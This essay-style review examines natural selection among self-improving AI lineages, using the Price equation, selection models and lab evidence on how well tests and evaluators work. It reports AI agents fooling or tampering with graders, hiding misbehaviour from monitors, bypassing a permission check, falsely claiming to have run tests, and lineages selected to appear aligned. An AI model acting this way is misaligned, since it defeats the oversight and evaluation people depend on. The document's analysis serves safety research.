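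Competition has a similar effect on rules of conduct. Hendrycks compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has more ways to make a profit because it can also break the law when it expects to go undetected. If their owners compete in the same market, he expects the second AI to do better and its owner's rivals to copy it. Developers who cared about safety could still build careful systems, but these would make up a shrinking share of all AI systems.

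The example assumes that nobody reacts to the difference. Customers may avoid a company whose AI cheats its suppliers, insurers may charge it more, and courts may close it. With enough of these reactions, the law-abiding system is more profitable. Hendrycks's browser example can also be used against his argument. Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow, insecure and incompatible with many websites, so selection gave people something closer to what they wanted. On social media, which he also discusses, selection often spreads material that harms users. The difference seems to lie in what users can notice and act on. They notice a slow browser within seconds, but a feed's effects on their mood may take years to appear and are hard to trace.

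Hendrycks thinks unprecedented international and economic coordination could prevent the competition that drives the process, and he proposes better objectives for AIs, inspection of their internal workings, and regulation. He argues that selection may become a dominant force if people leave it alone, not that control is impossible.

### The Price equation and two lineages

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation to show that this reasoning applies outside biology. The equation contains no genes. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

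Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the value of the trait in one member of the population, and z̄ is the population average. A member leaves w descendants, and the average number is w̄. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its descendants. The first term, based on the covariance of w and z, is the effect of selection. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term is the effect of changes between parent and child, whatever causes them.

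Suppose two lineages of AI systems differ in how carefully they are tested. The careful lineage tests every new version thoroughly, and the number of its systems in use doubles every 4 months. The careless lineage skips most of the tests and doubles every 3 months. At the start, 1 system in 100 is careless. In a year the careful lineage grows eightfold and the careless one sixteenfold, so the ratio of careless to careful systems doubles every year. Since that ratio starts at 1 to 99, the careless share reaches half after log₂ 99, or about 6.6, years.

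The Price equation gives the same result for the first year. Let z be 1 for a careless system and 0 for a careful one, so z̄ is 0.01. The average number of descendants is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 16 = 8.08. The covariance is 0.16 − 8.08 × 0.01 = 0.0792, and dividing it by 8.08 gives 0.0098. Every descendant is the same type as its parent, so the second term is zero, and the careless share rises from 1% to 1.98%.

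No parent in this example prefers carelessness. Every careful parent produces careful children, and the careful lineage grows almost a millionfold in the 6.6 years. It becomes a minority only because the careless lineage grows faster. Even if only one in a million systems is careless at first, the careless share reaches half in about 20 years.

The example makes the strong assumption that the difference in growth is constant. If customers or inspectors impose delays that slow the careless lineage to one doubling every 4 months, its share stays at 1%. People might also leave the growth rates alone and correct the systems instead. If they find half of the careless systems at the end of each year and make them careful, the second term of the equation is 0.01 × 16 × (−0.5)/8.08, or −0.0099, which cancels the effect of selection. Finding half of all careless systems every year may be difficult,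 but it's a definite requirement that people might meet.

This also clarifies what each of the three claims requires. The environment selects for a trait if the first term isn't zero. It outweighs the choices of parents and developers if the first term is larger than an opposing second term. The equation doesn't show whether people can steer the process, because it only records the growth rates and changes that occurred and is true of any population, including one in which the breeders get everything they want.

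Mahoney's model is a limiting case of the equation. If every parent leaves exactly one successor and no lineage dies, w is the same for all parents and the covariance is zero. All change then comes from the second term, which includes the effect of each parent's choice among its children. When lineages can multiply or die at different rates, those differences can also cause change, so the parents no longer control all of it, though they may still have most of the influence.

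### People as breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. They deny that we can infer much about the resulting traits from this, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. As intelligent agents direct it more towards a goal, it resembles evolution in the wild less, and we have less reason to expect the traits of wild animals. They compare this to domestication. Dogs descend from wolves through variation, inheritance and differences in breeding, but people chose which dogs bred, and they often preferred tame ones. AI developers could likewise favour obedience and a lack of aggression, even in a fiercely competitive market, if their customers want those traits.

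In a forum post, also called *The selfish machine*, Boudry writes that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is and that the two philosophers have spent years trying to persuade each other. Their joint conclusion is conditional, because they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision.

Domestication is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish systems. It doesn't guarantee good ones, because breeders improve only the traits they select for and sometimes introduce harmful ones in the process. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. Darwin's complaint that breeders can act only on visible characters is more serious here, since an AI may adjust its visible behaviour to please the breeder. In Harris's model, selection favours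 deception whenever deceiving the human evaluators earns a program more computing than honest work would. He thinks objective criteria could reduce the danger. For example, if a program is asked to factor a number, multiplying the factors checks its answer without relying on a human grader whom it could flatter.

The breeder could also be a parent AI, as Mahoney wanted. It would have some advantages over a human breeder, since it could inspect its children's code and work at their speed. But its lineage could still become rare if careless rivals grew faster, and a child could do well by exploiting weaknesses in the parent's tests.

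### Exact copies and protected goals

Selection needs variation, and software doesn't have to vary. When the subject came up again on the Extropians list in September 2000, one side argued that postbiological beings would copy themselves imperfectly and compete for limited resources, which is all Darwinian evolution needs. A member who signed as Samantha replied that their replication could be "as perfect as desired". This is realistic, because a computer can compare checksums, short codes calculated from a whole file, and reject any copy that differs from the original by even a single bit. A lineage that copied itself this way would have almost no accidental mutations.

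A parent that wants better children has to change something, and a change can have effects the parent didn't intend. The parent can limit this risk by copying its goal and its rule for choosing successors exactly, while experimenting with everything else. A Gödel machine can change even its goal, but only after proving that the change serves the old goal. Where these methods work, careless variants should rarely arise within the lineage, which keeps the second term of the Price equation close to zero.

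Exact copying doesn't affect the first term. A careless lineage that already exists can copy its carelessness just as exactly and keep growing. Exact copying therefore keeps a lineage from drifting but also makes selection between lineages more effective, which is what Branwen thinks companies lack.

Samantha then saw another difficulty with her own reply. AIs can copy themselves much faster than they can gather the matter and energy they need. A program that doubled every hour would need nearly 17 million computers by the end of its first day. It would run short of machines long before then, and its copies would compete for them even if they were all identical. Competition between identical copies selects for nothing, but any variant that was better at acquiring machines would have an immediate advantage.

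### A lineage without rivals

Selection might not matter if one AI became so powerful that it had no rivals. Dan C., a member of the Extropians list, argued in July 1998 that selection applies to populations, and that only one superintelligence would be important to humanity, the one that emerged from our own singularity. He wrote that it would also control its own motivations, so selection need not shape them.

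Hanson replied on 21 July that he was puzzled by the idea of a grand single entity with no replication or mutation in any of its parts. Such a system would presumably have modules to deal with complexity. If the modules varied somewhat in their strategies and some expanded while others didn't, selection could act among them. He added that control over one's motivations was nothing new, since cultures choose what to teach the young, and selection has still had a large effect on which cultures exist today.

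A module that could copy itself at the expense of the others would be a problem, much as cancer is for an animal. But animals suppress most cancers for decades, even though their cells divide trillions of times, and an AI could have stronger defences. It could prevent modules from copying themselves and check that each one matched an approved version. The comparison with cultures is also loose, because no culture has had a central authority able to inspect and restore every member's beliefs. Branwen also doubts that selection shapes cultures much, because large ones rarely die out.

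A single dominant lineage could probably keep selection weak for a long time. Selection is therefore not strictly inevitable, which weakens the necessity argument. But this offers little comfort to people who worry about control, because a lineage with no rivals has nothing to remove it if its criterion for choosing successors is wrong. Hendrycks thinks a single dominant lineage is unlikely. He expects many systems to become competent gradually, and several companies already train rival lineages.

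### When helping people pays

People can influence AI systems in ways other than breeding them, because the systems also depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when this dependence would lead natural selection to favour AIs that help people. In their model, each copy of an AI either behaves in an aligned way, using some of its resources to serve humans, or is self-directed and uses all of them to replicate itself. Copies inherit the probability of aligned behaviour from their lineage.

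Dependence alone isn't enough to favour alignment. If aligned AIs make humanity richer, and people then build more data centres for everyone, self-directed AIs get the same benefit without contributing. Aligned lineages need some advantage that their competitors don't share. Lo and Zhao find one in how AIs recover from failures. Copies of the same AI tend to fail together because they share weights and infrastructure, so alignment works as a kind of insurance if people restore the aligned copies first.

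An invented example shows how selection in the model can favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour. In a normal year, each aligned copy leaves two copies and each self-directed copy leaves three. One year in five, the whole lineage fails, and people restore every aligned copy but no self-directed ones. Over five years, a fully aligned lineage grows by a factor of 2⁴ × 1 = 16, while a fully self-directed one dies out (3⁴ × 0 = 0). If each copy instead has a 60% chance of behaving as aligned, it leaves an average of 2.4 copies in a normal year, and 60% of the lineage is restored in the bad one. That lineage grows by a factor of 2.4⁴ × 0.6, or about 20, which is more than either of the others.

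Now suppose people are worse at telling the copies apart, so they also restore half of the self-directed ones. The fully self-directed lineage then grows by 81 × 0.5, or about 40, compared with about 27 for the mixed lineage and 16 for the aligned one. Selection now favours no alignment at all. The result is the same if people judge perfectly but self-directed copies have learned to restore half of their own number. Lo and Zhao prove that their model has a threshold for the minimum accuracy in deciding which AIs to restore and another for the maximum ability of AIs to restore themselves.

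These conditions may not last. AIs can invest in repairing themselves. Their numbers can also outgrow the help available: a workforce able to restore a million copies would reach only 0.1% of a billion. Checking which AIs deserve restoration takes effort, but everyone shares the benefits, so people gain by leaving the checking to others. If too many do so, the advantage of alignment disappears. Even if some alignment remains, it may be too little to keep the human population from shrinking. But as long as AIs can't restore themselves at all, a decline in the human population also weakens AI, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions AI then can't drive humanity to extinction.

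Lo and Zhao also consider direct control, in which people penalise systems that they judge to be self-directed. Strong enough penalties give aligned systems the advantage if the only alternative is open self-direction. The result changes if AIs can appear aligned without being so. In another invented example, an aligned copy leaves two copies before penalties and a self-directed one leaves three. Evaluators penalise 80% of the self-directed copies and, by mistake, 10% of the aligned ones. A third type uses resources to look aligned, leaves 1.8 copies and always escapes the penalty.

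| Copies lost per penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Only appears aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1.6 | 1.72 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

With light penalties, the most successful strategy is open self-direction, and with heavy ones it is deception. Alignment is the most successful only with penalties in between, a range that would widen if evaluators made fewer mistakes or deception carried a greater disadvantage. Harsher penalties are therefore no substitute for more accurate judgments. Lo and Zhao also find that alignment established by control gradually disappears after the control ends, unless people continue to reward it in some other way.

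These results come from a model, and how worrying they are depends largely on its assumptions. Lo and Zhao support the part about deception with two observations. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues reported that AI models penalised for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning learned to hide it when the pressure was strong. In an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, many of about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In both cases, AI systems responded to an evaluator instead of to its purpose. Neither case involves lineages competing over generations, which is what the model describes. In the model, people can steer the selection of AIs as long as they control which ones run and can judge them well enough.

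### Evidence that unwanted traits persist

Selection can build up an unwanted trait only if the trait survives from one version to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) collects much of the relevant research. It uses "evolutionary safety" to mean the study of how safety properties weaken, persist or recover as AI systems build on the results of their own improvement.

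In the main example, two coding agents find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record, so the shortcut isn't passed on. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it to later tasks. Developers may then train a new model on records of that work, and the model may learn the shortcut without having encountered the original problem.

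Most of the paper classifies risks. Gong and colleagues describe six ways in which risk can develop, including gradual shifts in an agent's priorities, contamination of its stored experience and changes in the evaluator that selects its updates. They also distinguish five places where an unsafe change can persist or affect later changes, from an agent's memory to the procedures it uses to improve. Researchers can use this classification to decide where to look for failures, but it isn't evidence of how often those failures happen.

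The evidence comes from other researchers' experiments, most of which did not involve repeated self-improvement. Studies of "sleeper agents" found that hidden behaviour planted in a model can survive later safety training. Research on "subliminal learning" found that one model can pass a trait to another through data it generates, even when the data does not openly express that trait. Other experiments found that models that learned to cheat on their training rewards also misbehaved in other situations.

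Gong and colleagues caution that studies of safety failures don't necessarily show risk accumulating under recursive self-improvement, and that changes in behaviour after training don't by themselves establish drift across updates. If several descendants of one system fail in the same way, they may have inherited the fault, or each may have acquired it separately from similar training. To tell which happened, researchers would have to trace where each change came from and test the descendants independently.

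In Lewontin's terms, the experiments are fairly good evidence that unwanted traits can be heritable. They don't show that systems with those traits spread faster than others, or that selection has yet made any such trait more common over many generations. Gong and colleagues also describe how developers might prevent such traits from spreading. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and ignores permission violations will keep approving the agent with the stolen shortcut. If the evaluator also runs a security check and rejects every update that fails, the shortcut lowers the agent's chance of leaving descendants, at least for as long as the check can detect it.

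## How accurate a parent's test must be

Mahoney doubted his own last proposal, in which agents invent problems and play to the death. He suspected that the average child would be less intelligent than its parent, and that the test would be too weak to make up for it. The same worry applies to other tests of modified children. But a parent doesn't have to keep an average child. If some children are better than the parent and the test identifies them often enough, the lineage will improve even though most changes are harmful. How accurate the test has to be depends on how much worse the average child is and how much the children differ.

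### A model of an unreliable test

A simple model shows how these quantities interact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers and arbitrary units of ability. In each generation, the parent makes one child. The child's ability minus the parent's follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean −m and standard deviation s. The test adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation t, and the child replaces the parent if it scores higher. Let r = √(s² + t²), and let F and f be the standard normal distribution and density functions. The expected gain per generation is

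−m F(−m/r) + (s²/r) f(m/r)

F(−m/r) is the probability that the child replaces the parent, so the first term is the loss from accepting that share of children at random. The second term is the benefit of favouring better children, which shrinks as the test gets noisier.

Suppose m is 0.5 and s is 1, so about 31% of children are better than their parent. The lineage gains 0.20 units per generation with a perfect test and 0.08 with t = 1, but loses 0.13 with t = 4. It breaks even at about t = 1.66. Improvement can therefore continue even when a test's errors are larger than the typical difference between children, but Mahoney is right about tests much worse than that.

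A parent can improve a noisy test by repeating it, since averaging k independent tests divides t by √k. If t is 4 for a single test, a lineage still declines slightly with five tests per child but improves slightly with six. Sixteen tests reduce t to 1.

Making more children is less dependable. The table shows the expected gain when the parent tests each child once and keeps the highest scorer only if it appears better than the parent.

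| Test error (t) | 1 child | 2 children | 10 children | 100 children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.36 | +1.04 | +2.01 |
| 1 | +0.08 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +1.27 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.13 | +0.11 |

With the noisiest test, two children are worse than one. The second child gives a bad program another chance to beat the parent by luck, and the test is too noisy to make up for this by identifying the better of the two. The gain becomes positive only at about 32 children. If the parent has time for 16 tests, it gains 0.08 by testing one child 16 times but loses 0.07 by testing 16 children once each.

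The parent can also require a child to have a clear lead on the test before the child replaces it. In this model, the best lead to require is m × t²/s², which is 8 units when t is 4. Only about 2% of children then pass, and the gain is 0.0017 per generation, so the lineage needs almost 600 generations to improve by one unit. Some lead will work however noisy the test is, as long as the errors average zero and the parent knows roughly how large they are. Under these assumptions, the problem Mahoney raises slows improvement but doesn't prevent it.

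The model keeps m and s constant, but both change in real lineages. Language models seem to start with m below zero, since six of the first seven children that ELITE produced in one run were much better than their parent. The average change probably becomes less helpful once a lineage has corrected its obvious faults, so the lineage's test has to become more accurate.

### How often a simple test keeps a worse child

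Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured how often a parent makes this kind of mistake. Their agents rewrote their own reasoning procedures, memory and workflows over 30 rounds on two reading comprehension benchmarks and one programming benchmark. A "greedy" rule kept every child that scored higher than its parent on tasks from a fixed pool of 200. On average, 45.59% of the changes it kept were not improvements when judged on 300 separate tasks.

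The greedy lineages' scores still rose by an average of 23.6 percentage points across the three benchmarks and two language models, compared with 24.8 for TRUST, a more careful rule that Gao and colleagues designed. The greedy rule did better than TRUST in two of the six combinations of benchmark and model. Its good changes must have been much larger than its bad ones, so a high rate of mistakes did limited harm. The largest decline during a run averaged about 5 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. Such declines matter more if a lineage has to work reliably at every stage, or if later gains are small enough for one bad change to cancel several good ones.

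### Reusing one benchmark

A benchmark becomes less reliable when a parent uses it repeatedly. Suppose a parent makes 100 children that are exactly as good as it is, each with a 50% chance of solving any task, and tests them on 200 tasks. On average, the best child will score about 59% by luck. On new tasks, it will probably score about 50%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent did worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks that guided its search, so it had probably benefited from the same kind of luck.

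Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. In Lu's example, a hidden test consists of one task chosen at random from ten, and each of ten children can solve a different task. Any particular child has a 10% chance of passing, but if the parent tries them one after another, one is certain to pass. Each rejection also gives the parent information about the test by ruling out a task.

A parent can also misuse repetition by testing a child until it passes. If a bad child has a one-in-four chance of passing each time, three independent attempts give it about a 58% chance (37/64) of passing at least once. Requiring it to pass at least two of the three reduces the chance to about 16% (5/32).

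*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) argues that what matters is whether a system's way of modifying itself preserves the statistical safety of the whole set of systems it could become. A more varied set gives a lineage more chances to find a program that fits a particular benchmark by accident.

### Errors that more testing doesn't remove

Averaging removes errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a child's score, but not errors that always shift it in the same direction. If a child plays better chess and worse poker than its parent, more games of chess will measure the gain more precisely without revealing the loss.

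Yampolskiy worries about faults too small to affect performance. Tests don't detect these faults, so they can pass from parent to child and build on one another, like mutations. Eventually they may break the system or damage its ability to judge later generations. In the model, t would then grow as the lineage aged. This is plausible for any system that rewrites its own evaluation code, but Yampolskiy argues for it only by analogy.

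A test can also become inaccurate once somebody starts using the child. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated worlds that respond to each new version, such as simplified poker games in which the opponents adapt. In 90 cases, they compared the updates that scored best on a quick test with those that were best after the world had responded. In 51 of those cases, the two lists had no updates in common. In one set of poker experiments, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements were harmful after opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% were harmful after eight steps.

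They also prove that a test can be almost perfect overall and still fail on every choice a lineage faces. For example, a test might rank 1,000 programs correctly except for one neighbouring pair, which it reverses. If the parent is the better of that pair and proposes the other as its successor, the test will approve the change every time. The damage from one such mistake is small, because neighbours in the ranking are nearly equal. But a parent needs a test that is accurate on the particular changes it proposes, and a good average over all programs doesn't guarantee this.

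Some children score higher without being better. Sakana AI reports that agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, and later relied on these false reports. When the researchers asked the system to correct this, many of its changes helped, but one version got a perfect score by defeating the check instead of stopping the behaviour. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool or tamper with their grader are another example.

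Gaming a test is worse than random error because a parent that searches through more children is more likely to choose one that games the test. Suppose one child in 100 gets top marks by gaming the test. A parent that makes one child will get such a child 1% of the time, but a parent that makes 100 children and keeps the highest scorer will choose one about 63% of the time.

### When the parent writes its own test

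Mahoney's parent has to do the judging itself, so the obvious design is to let it write and mark the tests. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on its own grades for its own answers, and over three rounds it got better at both answering and grading. But the result doesn't show how long this can continue before the model's grading mistakes start to steer its training.

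Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, tested a harder case, in which language models wrote both programs to play Atari video games and the tests for those programs. The models could change both over ten rounds, while the researchers measured real performance in games the models couldn't see. In Pong, the final programs from six of the seven models scored −21, which is the worst possible result and slightly worse than random play, at −20.7. Yet these six programs scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on the tests the models had written for them.

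This can happen without intent to cheat. If a model misunderstands how the ball moves, it can make the same mistake in the program and in the test, so the test won't reveal it. It may also write tests that cover only easy situations. Guo and colleagues tried allowing only changes that made the tests stricter, but in the game Breakout this lowered the final score for four of six models.

They also give a mathematical limit on any rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let D be the largest difference between the probability of an observation when the child is at least as good as its parent and the probability of the same observation when it is worse. Then

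rate of false rejections + rate of false acceptances ≥ 1 − D

If D is 0.1, the two rates add up to at least 90%, so one of them is at least 45%. The parent can't do better by reasoning more carefully about the same evidence. This makes Mahoney's worry precise, but it doesn't show that D has to be small. For example, D is large when a parent checks the factors of a number, because a wrong answer looks completely different from a right one.

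Self-grading is most likely to fail when answers are hard to check and the grader makes the same mistakes as the candidate. In R-Zero, the majority answer became less reliable as the problems got harder, and one of the Red Queen system's predecessors favoured papers written by AI. Yampolskiy reports that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis had a related concern, that the structures at the top of a self-improving system have nothing above them to judge whether a change to them is good.

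Guo and colleagues address this with an audit that the agent can't see or change. It runs parent and child in a fixed set of hidden games and rejects the child if it does clearly worse. The agent learns only whether its child was accepted. In Breakout, the audit raised GPT-5.5's average final score from 7.4 to 15.2 and Gemini-3-Flash's from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. All six models did better with the audit, though each average comes from only three runs and some models' runs varied widely. Lu points out that the audit reuses its hidden games, so it isn't guaranteed to withstand the kind of repeated guessing described above.

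### Limiting the risk of a bad choice

Lu sets out conditions that are enough to limit the risk of choosing a worse successor. The parent must fix the child, the scoring method and the number of tasks before the test begins. Both then attempt the same tasks, which must be new. On each task, the difference between their scores lies between −1 and 1. The child becomes the successor only if its average lead is greater than

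τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, τ is the smallest improvement worth having, b is an allowance for differences between the test and real use, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong choice. With 400 tasks, a 5% risk, and both τ and b at zero, the child's success rate has to be 12.2 percentage points higher than its parent's.

That 5% risk applies to one comparison. The risks add up over many generations, so the parent needs an error budget. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten comparisons, it can allow 0.5% for each, which raises the required lead to 16.3 points. Rejected children count toward the budget too, because each could have been accepted by mistake.

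The rule is often stricter than necessary. In one of Lu's examples, with 16 tasks and a permitted risk of 5%, the actual risk is about 1.1%. A wrong value for b is more dangerous, because if the test always favours a child that is worse in real use, more tasks only make the parent more confident in a bad choice. The test results can't justify the value of b, so Lu's formula requires an independent reason for it.

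*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses an error budget instead of Schmidhuber's proofs. The system replaces the parent only when tests give strong enough evidence that the child scores higher on a fixed objective. This evidence shows less than a Gödel machine's proof would, because it compares the two programs only as they are now.

One method measures evidence as winnings in a bet. The parent starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, task after task, that the child will do better than the parent. If the child isn't better, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of the total ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The parent can therefore check the results at any time and accept the child as soon as the total reaches $20. This avoids the mistake of testing until a child passes, because earlier losses remain in the total.

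To cover a lineage of any length, Wu and colleagues allow the kth comparison an error risk of δ/(k(k + 1)). These risks never add up to more than δ, so the probability that the lineage ever accepts a child that isn't better is at most δ. If δ is 5%, the first comparison has a risk of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%.

In a demonstration with a small image-recognition network, the first proposed successor was compared with its parent on 25,000 images. It won on 3,941 and lost on 954, and the system accepted it. On separate images, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than its parent during development, but in the new comparison it won on 401 images and lost on 405, so the system kept the parent. This shows that the procedure can run, but two decisions are far too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

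Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this caution in a simulation with known answers, running 2,000 lineages that adjusted the settings of a numerical method. With a quick check of each child on eight tasks, 76.5% of lineages accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The statistical rule made no such mistakes and reached a slightly higher final success rate (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it used about nine times as many tests. An ordinary test with a fixed 5% risk each time did equally well with slightly less work.

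A strict rule may miss nearly all small improvements. The test would detect one modest improvement 28.7% of the time at a 5% risk, but only 4.6% of the time at the risk allowed for the tenth comparison. In four other simulations, lineages under the lifetime budget ended with lower ability than those using a fixed 5% risk.

Wu and colleagues also prove that if every test can supply only a limited strength of evidence, a lineage with a fixed lifetime risk budget will accept only a finite number of children. The permitted risk eventually becomes so small that even the strongest possible test result isn't enough to accept another child. The lineage may avoid this limit by making its tests larger over time, but each generation then requires more resources.

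Gao and colleagues found this caution excessive. In their experiments, one version of the rule never accepted a child, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Their own rule, TRUST, limits the share of accepted children that are bad, rather than the chance of ever accepting a bad one, so each accepted child allows a little more risk in later tests. TRUST also corrects for reused tasks, and it uses a language model to give a larger part of the error budget to children the model judges promising. The guarantee holds even if those judgments are wrong.

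On average, 2.78% of the changes that TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.59% for the greedy rule. With the chosen settings, the theorem behind TRUST guarantees only that the expected share of accepted children that are worse than their parents by 10 points or more is at most 30%. The low error rate in these experiments is therefore not guaranteed for other lineages. The theorem also assumes that the correction for reused tasks is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating the right size from the data.

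### Which remedies need outside information

A parent can reduce random error without any outside information by repeating tests, requiring a wider lead, keeping an error budget and making enough children. In some subjects it can also create new tasks at any time, for example by multiplying two new primes or starting a new game of chess. But if the criterion is skill at repairing the software that people use, the parent needs new examples from people, or a good reason to believe that its invented examples are similar enough to real ones.

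The allowance for real use almost always requires outside evidence. To learn how customers or rivals will respond to a child, the parent has to observe them or rely on somebody who has. It can get more from a limited number of trials by running them only where the results might change its decision. Wang and colleagues tried this with eight candidates in a driving simulation. The average loss from choosing the wrong candidate was 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the same number of trials was spread evenly. The benefit was also clear in one poker game, but small in another and uncertain in a third group of games.

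Hidden audits and protected evaluators also come from outside, at least at first. Wu and colleagues' guarantee requires an evaluator that the child can't rewrite. Mahoney's conditions would allow designers to install one at the start. But if an audit can overrule the parent, the parent no longer has sole authority to choose its successor. A fixed audit also becomes less reliable as the lineage keeps using it, unless it can generate new tasks.

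Testing can't replace missing information about the goal. Lu considers a person who privately chooses 0 or 1 and wants a machine to output the same digit. If nothing available to the machine depends on the choice, any test it uses either rejects both digits or might accept the wrong one. But the person has to reveal the digit only once. A designer can therefore give a parent its goal at the start, and the whole lineage can use it without asking again.

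## Who chooses the next model at AI laboratories

By late 2026, AI models wrote most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's research staff used about three workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own. People still decided which model came next. A model can do most of the work on its successor without choosing it, so the laboratories' figures have different implications for each of the four roles.

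### Proposing changes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

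In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate is also for people working with Claude, so it doesn't show how much Claude could do alone.

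On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over six months, however, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output.

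### Setting the criterion

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic similarly thinks people are, for now, better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

Anthropic has tested part of this judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model at the time won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions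 won only about 20% of the time.

A model that always overruled the researcher would therefore help in many sessions and gain nothing in most of the others. To choose well, it would have to predict when overruling would help. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can do this, because the judge had hindsight.

### Measuring

AI systems already do much of the work of evaluating AI. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. By this measure, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to judge whether its agents completed their tasks. But an AI judge may miss mistakes that it would have made itself.

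Other checks depend less on the judge's opinion. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Outsiders also do some checking, such as METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

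Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code so quickly. This gives the company a reason to have AI do more of the reviewing, even if nobody decides that an AI should choose its successor.

### Research with a test supplied by people

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents an unusually clear criterion. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared their results.

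Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, a method was judged by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. Raising the share of good answers from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They never saw the test questions. A separate program scored the methods and disqualified any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

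For all ten behaviours, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. On the seven behaviours for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

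The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. Chen and his co-authors excluded all 39 attempts.

A smaller experiment comes closer to Mahoney's hard case of a parent with a more intelligent child. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Opus is slightly stronger, scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 156 for Sonnet. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus that Anthropic released.

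So a weaker model can help improve a stronger one. But the audit measured whether Opus had improved, and people had chosen the ten behaviours, so Sonnet didn't have to judge the improvement itself. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no target to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Research without a fixed test

Much research has no score that an agent can try to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model have shifted. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the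 original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

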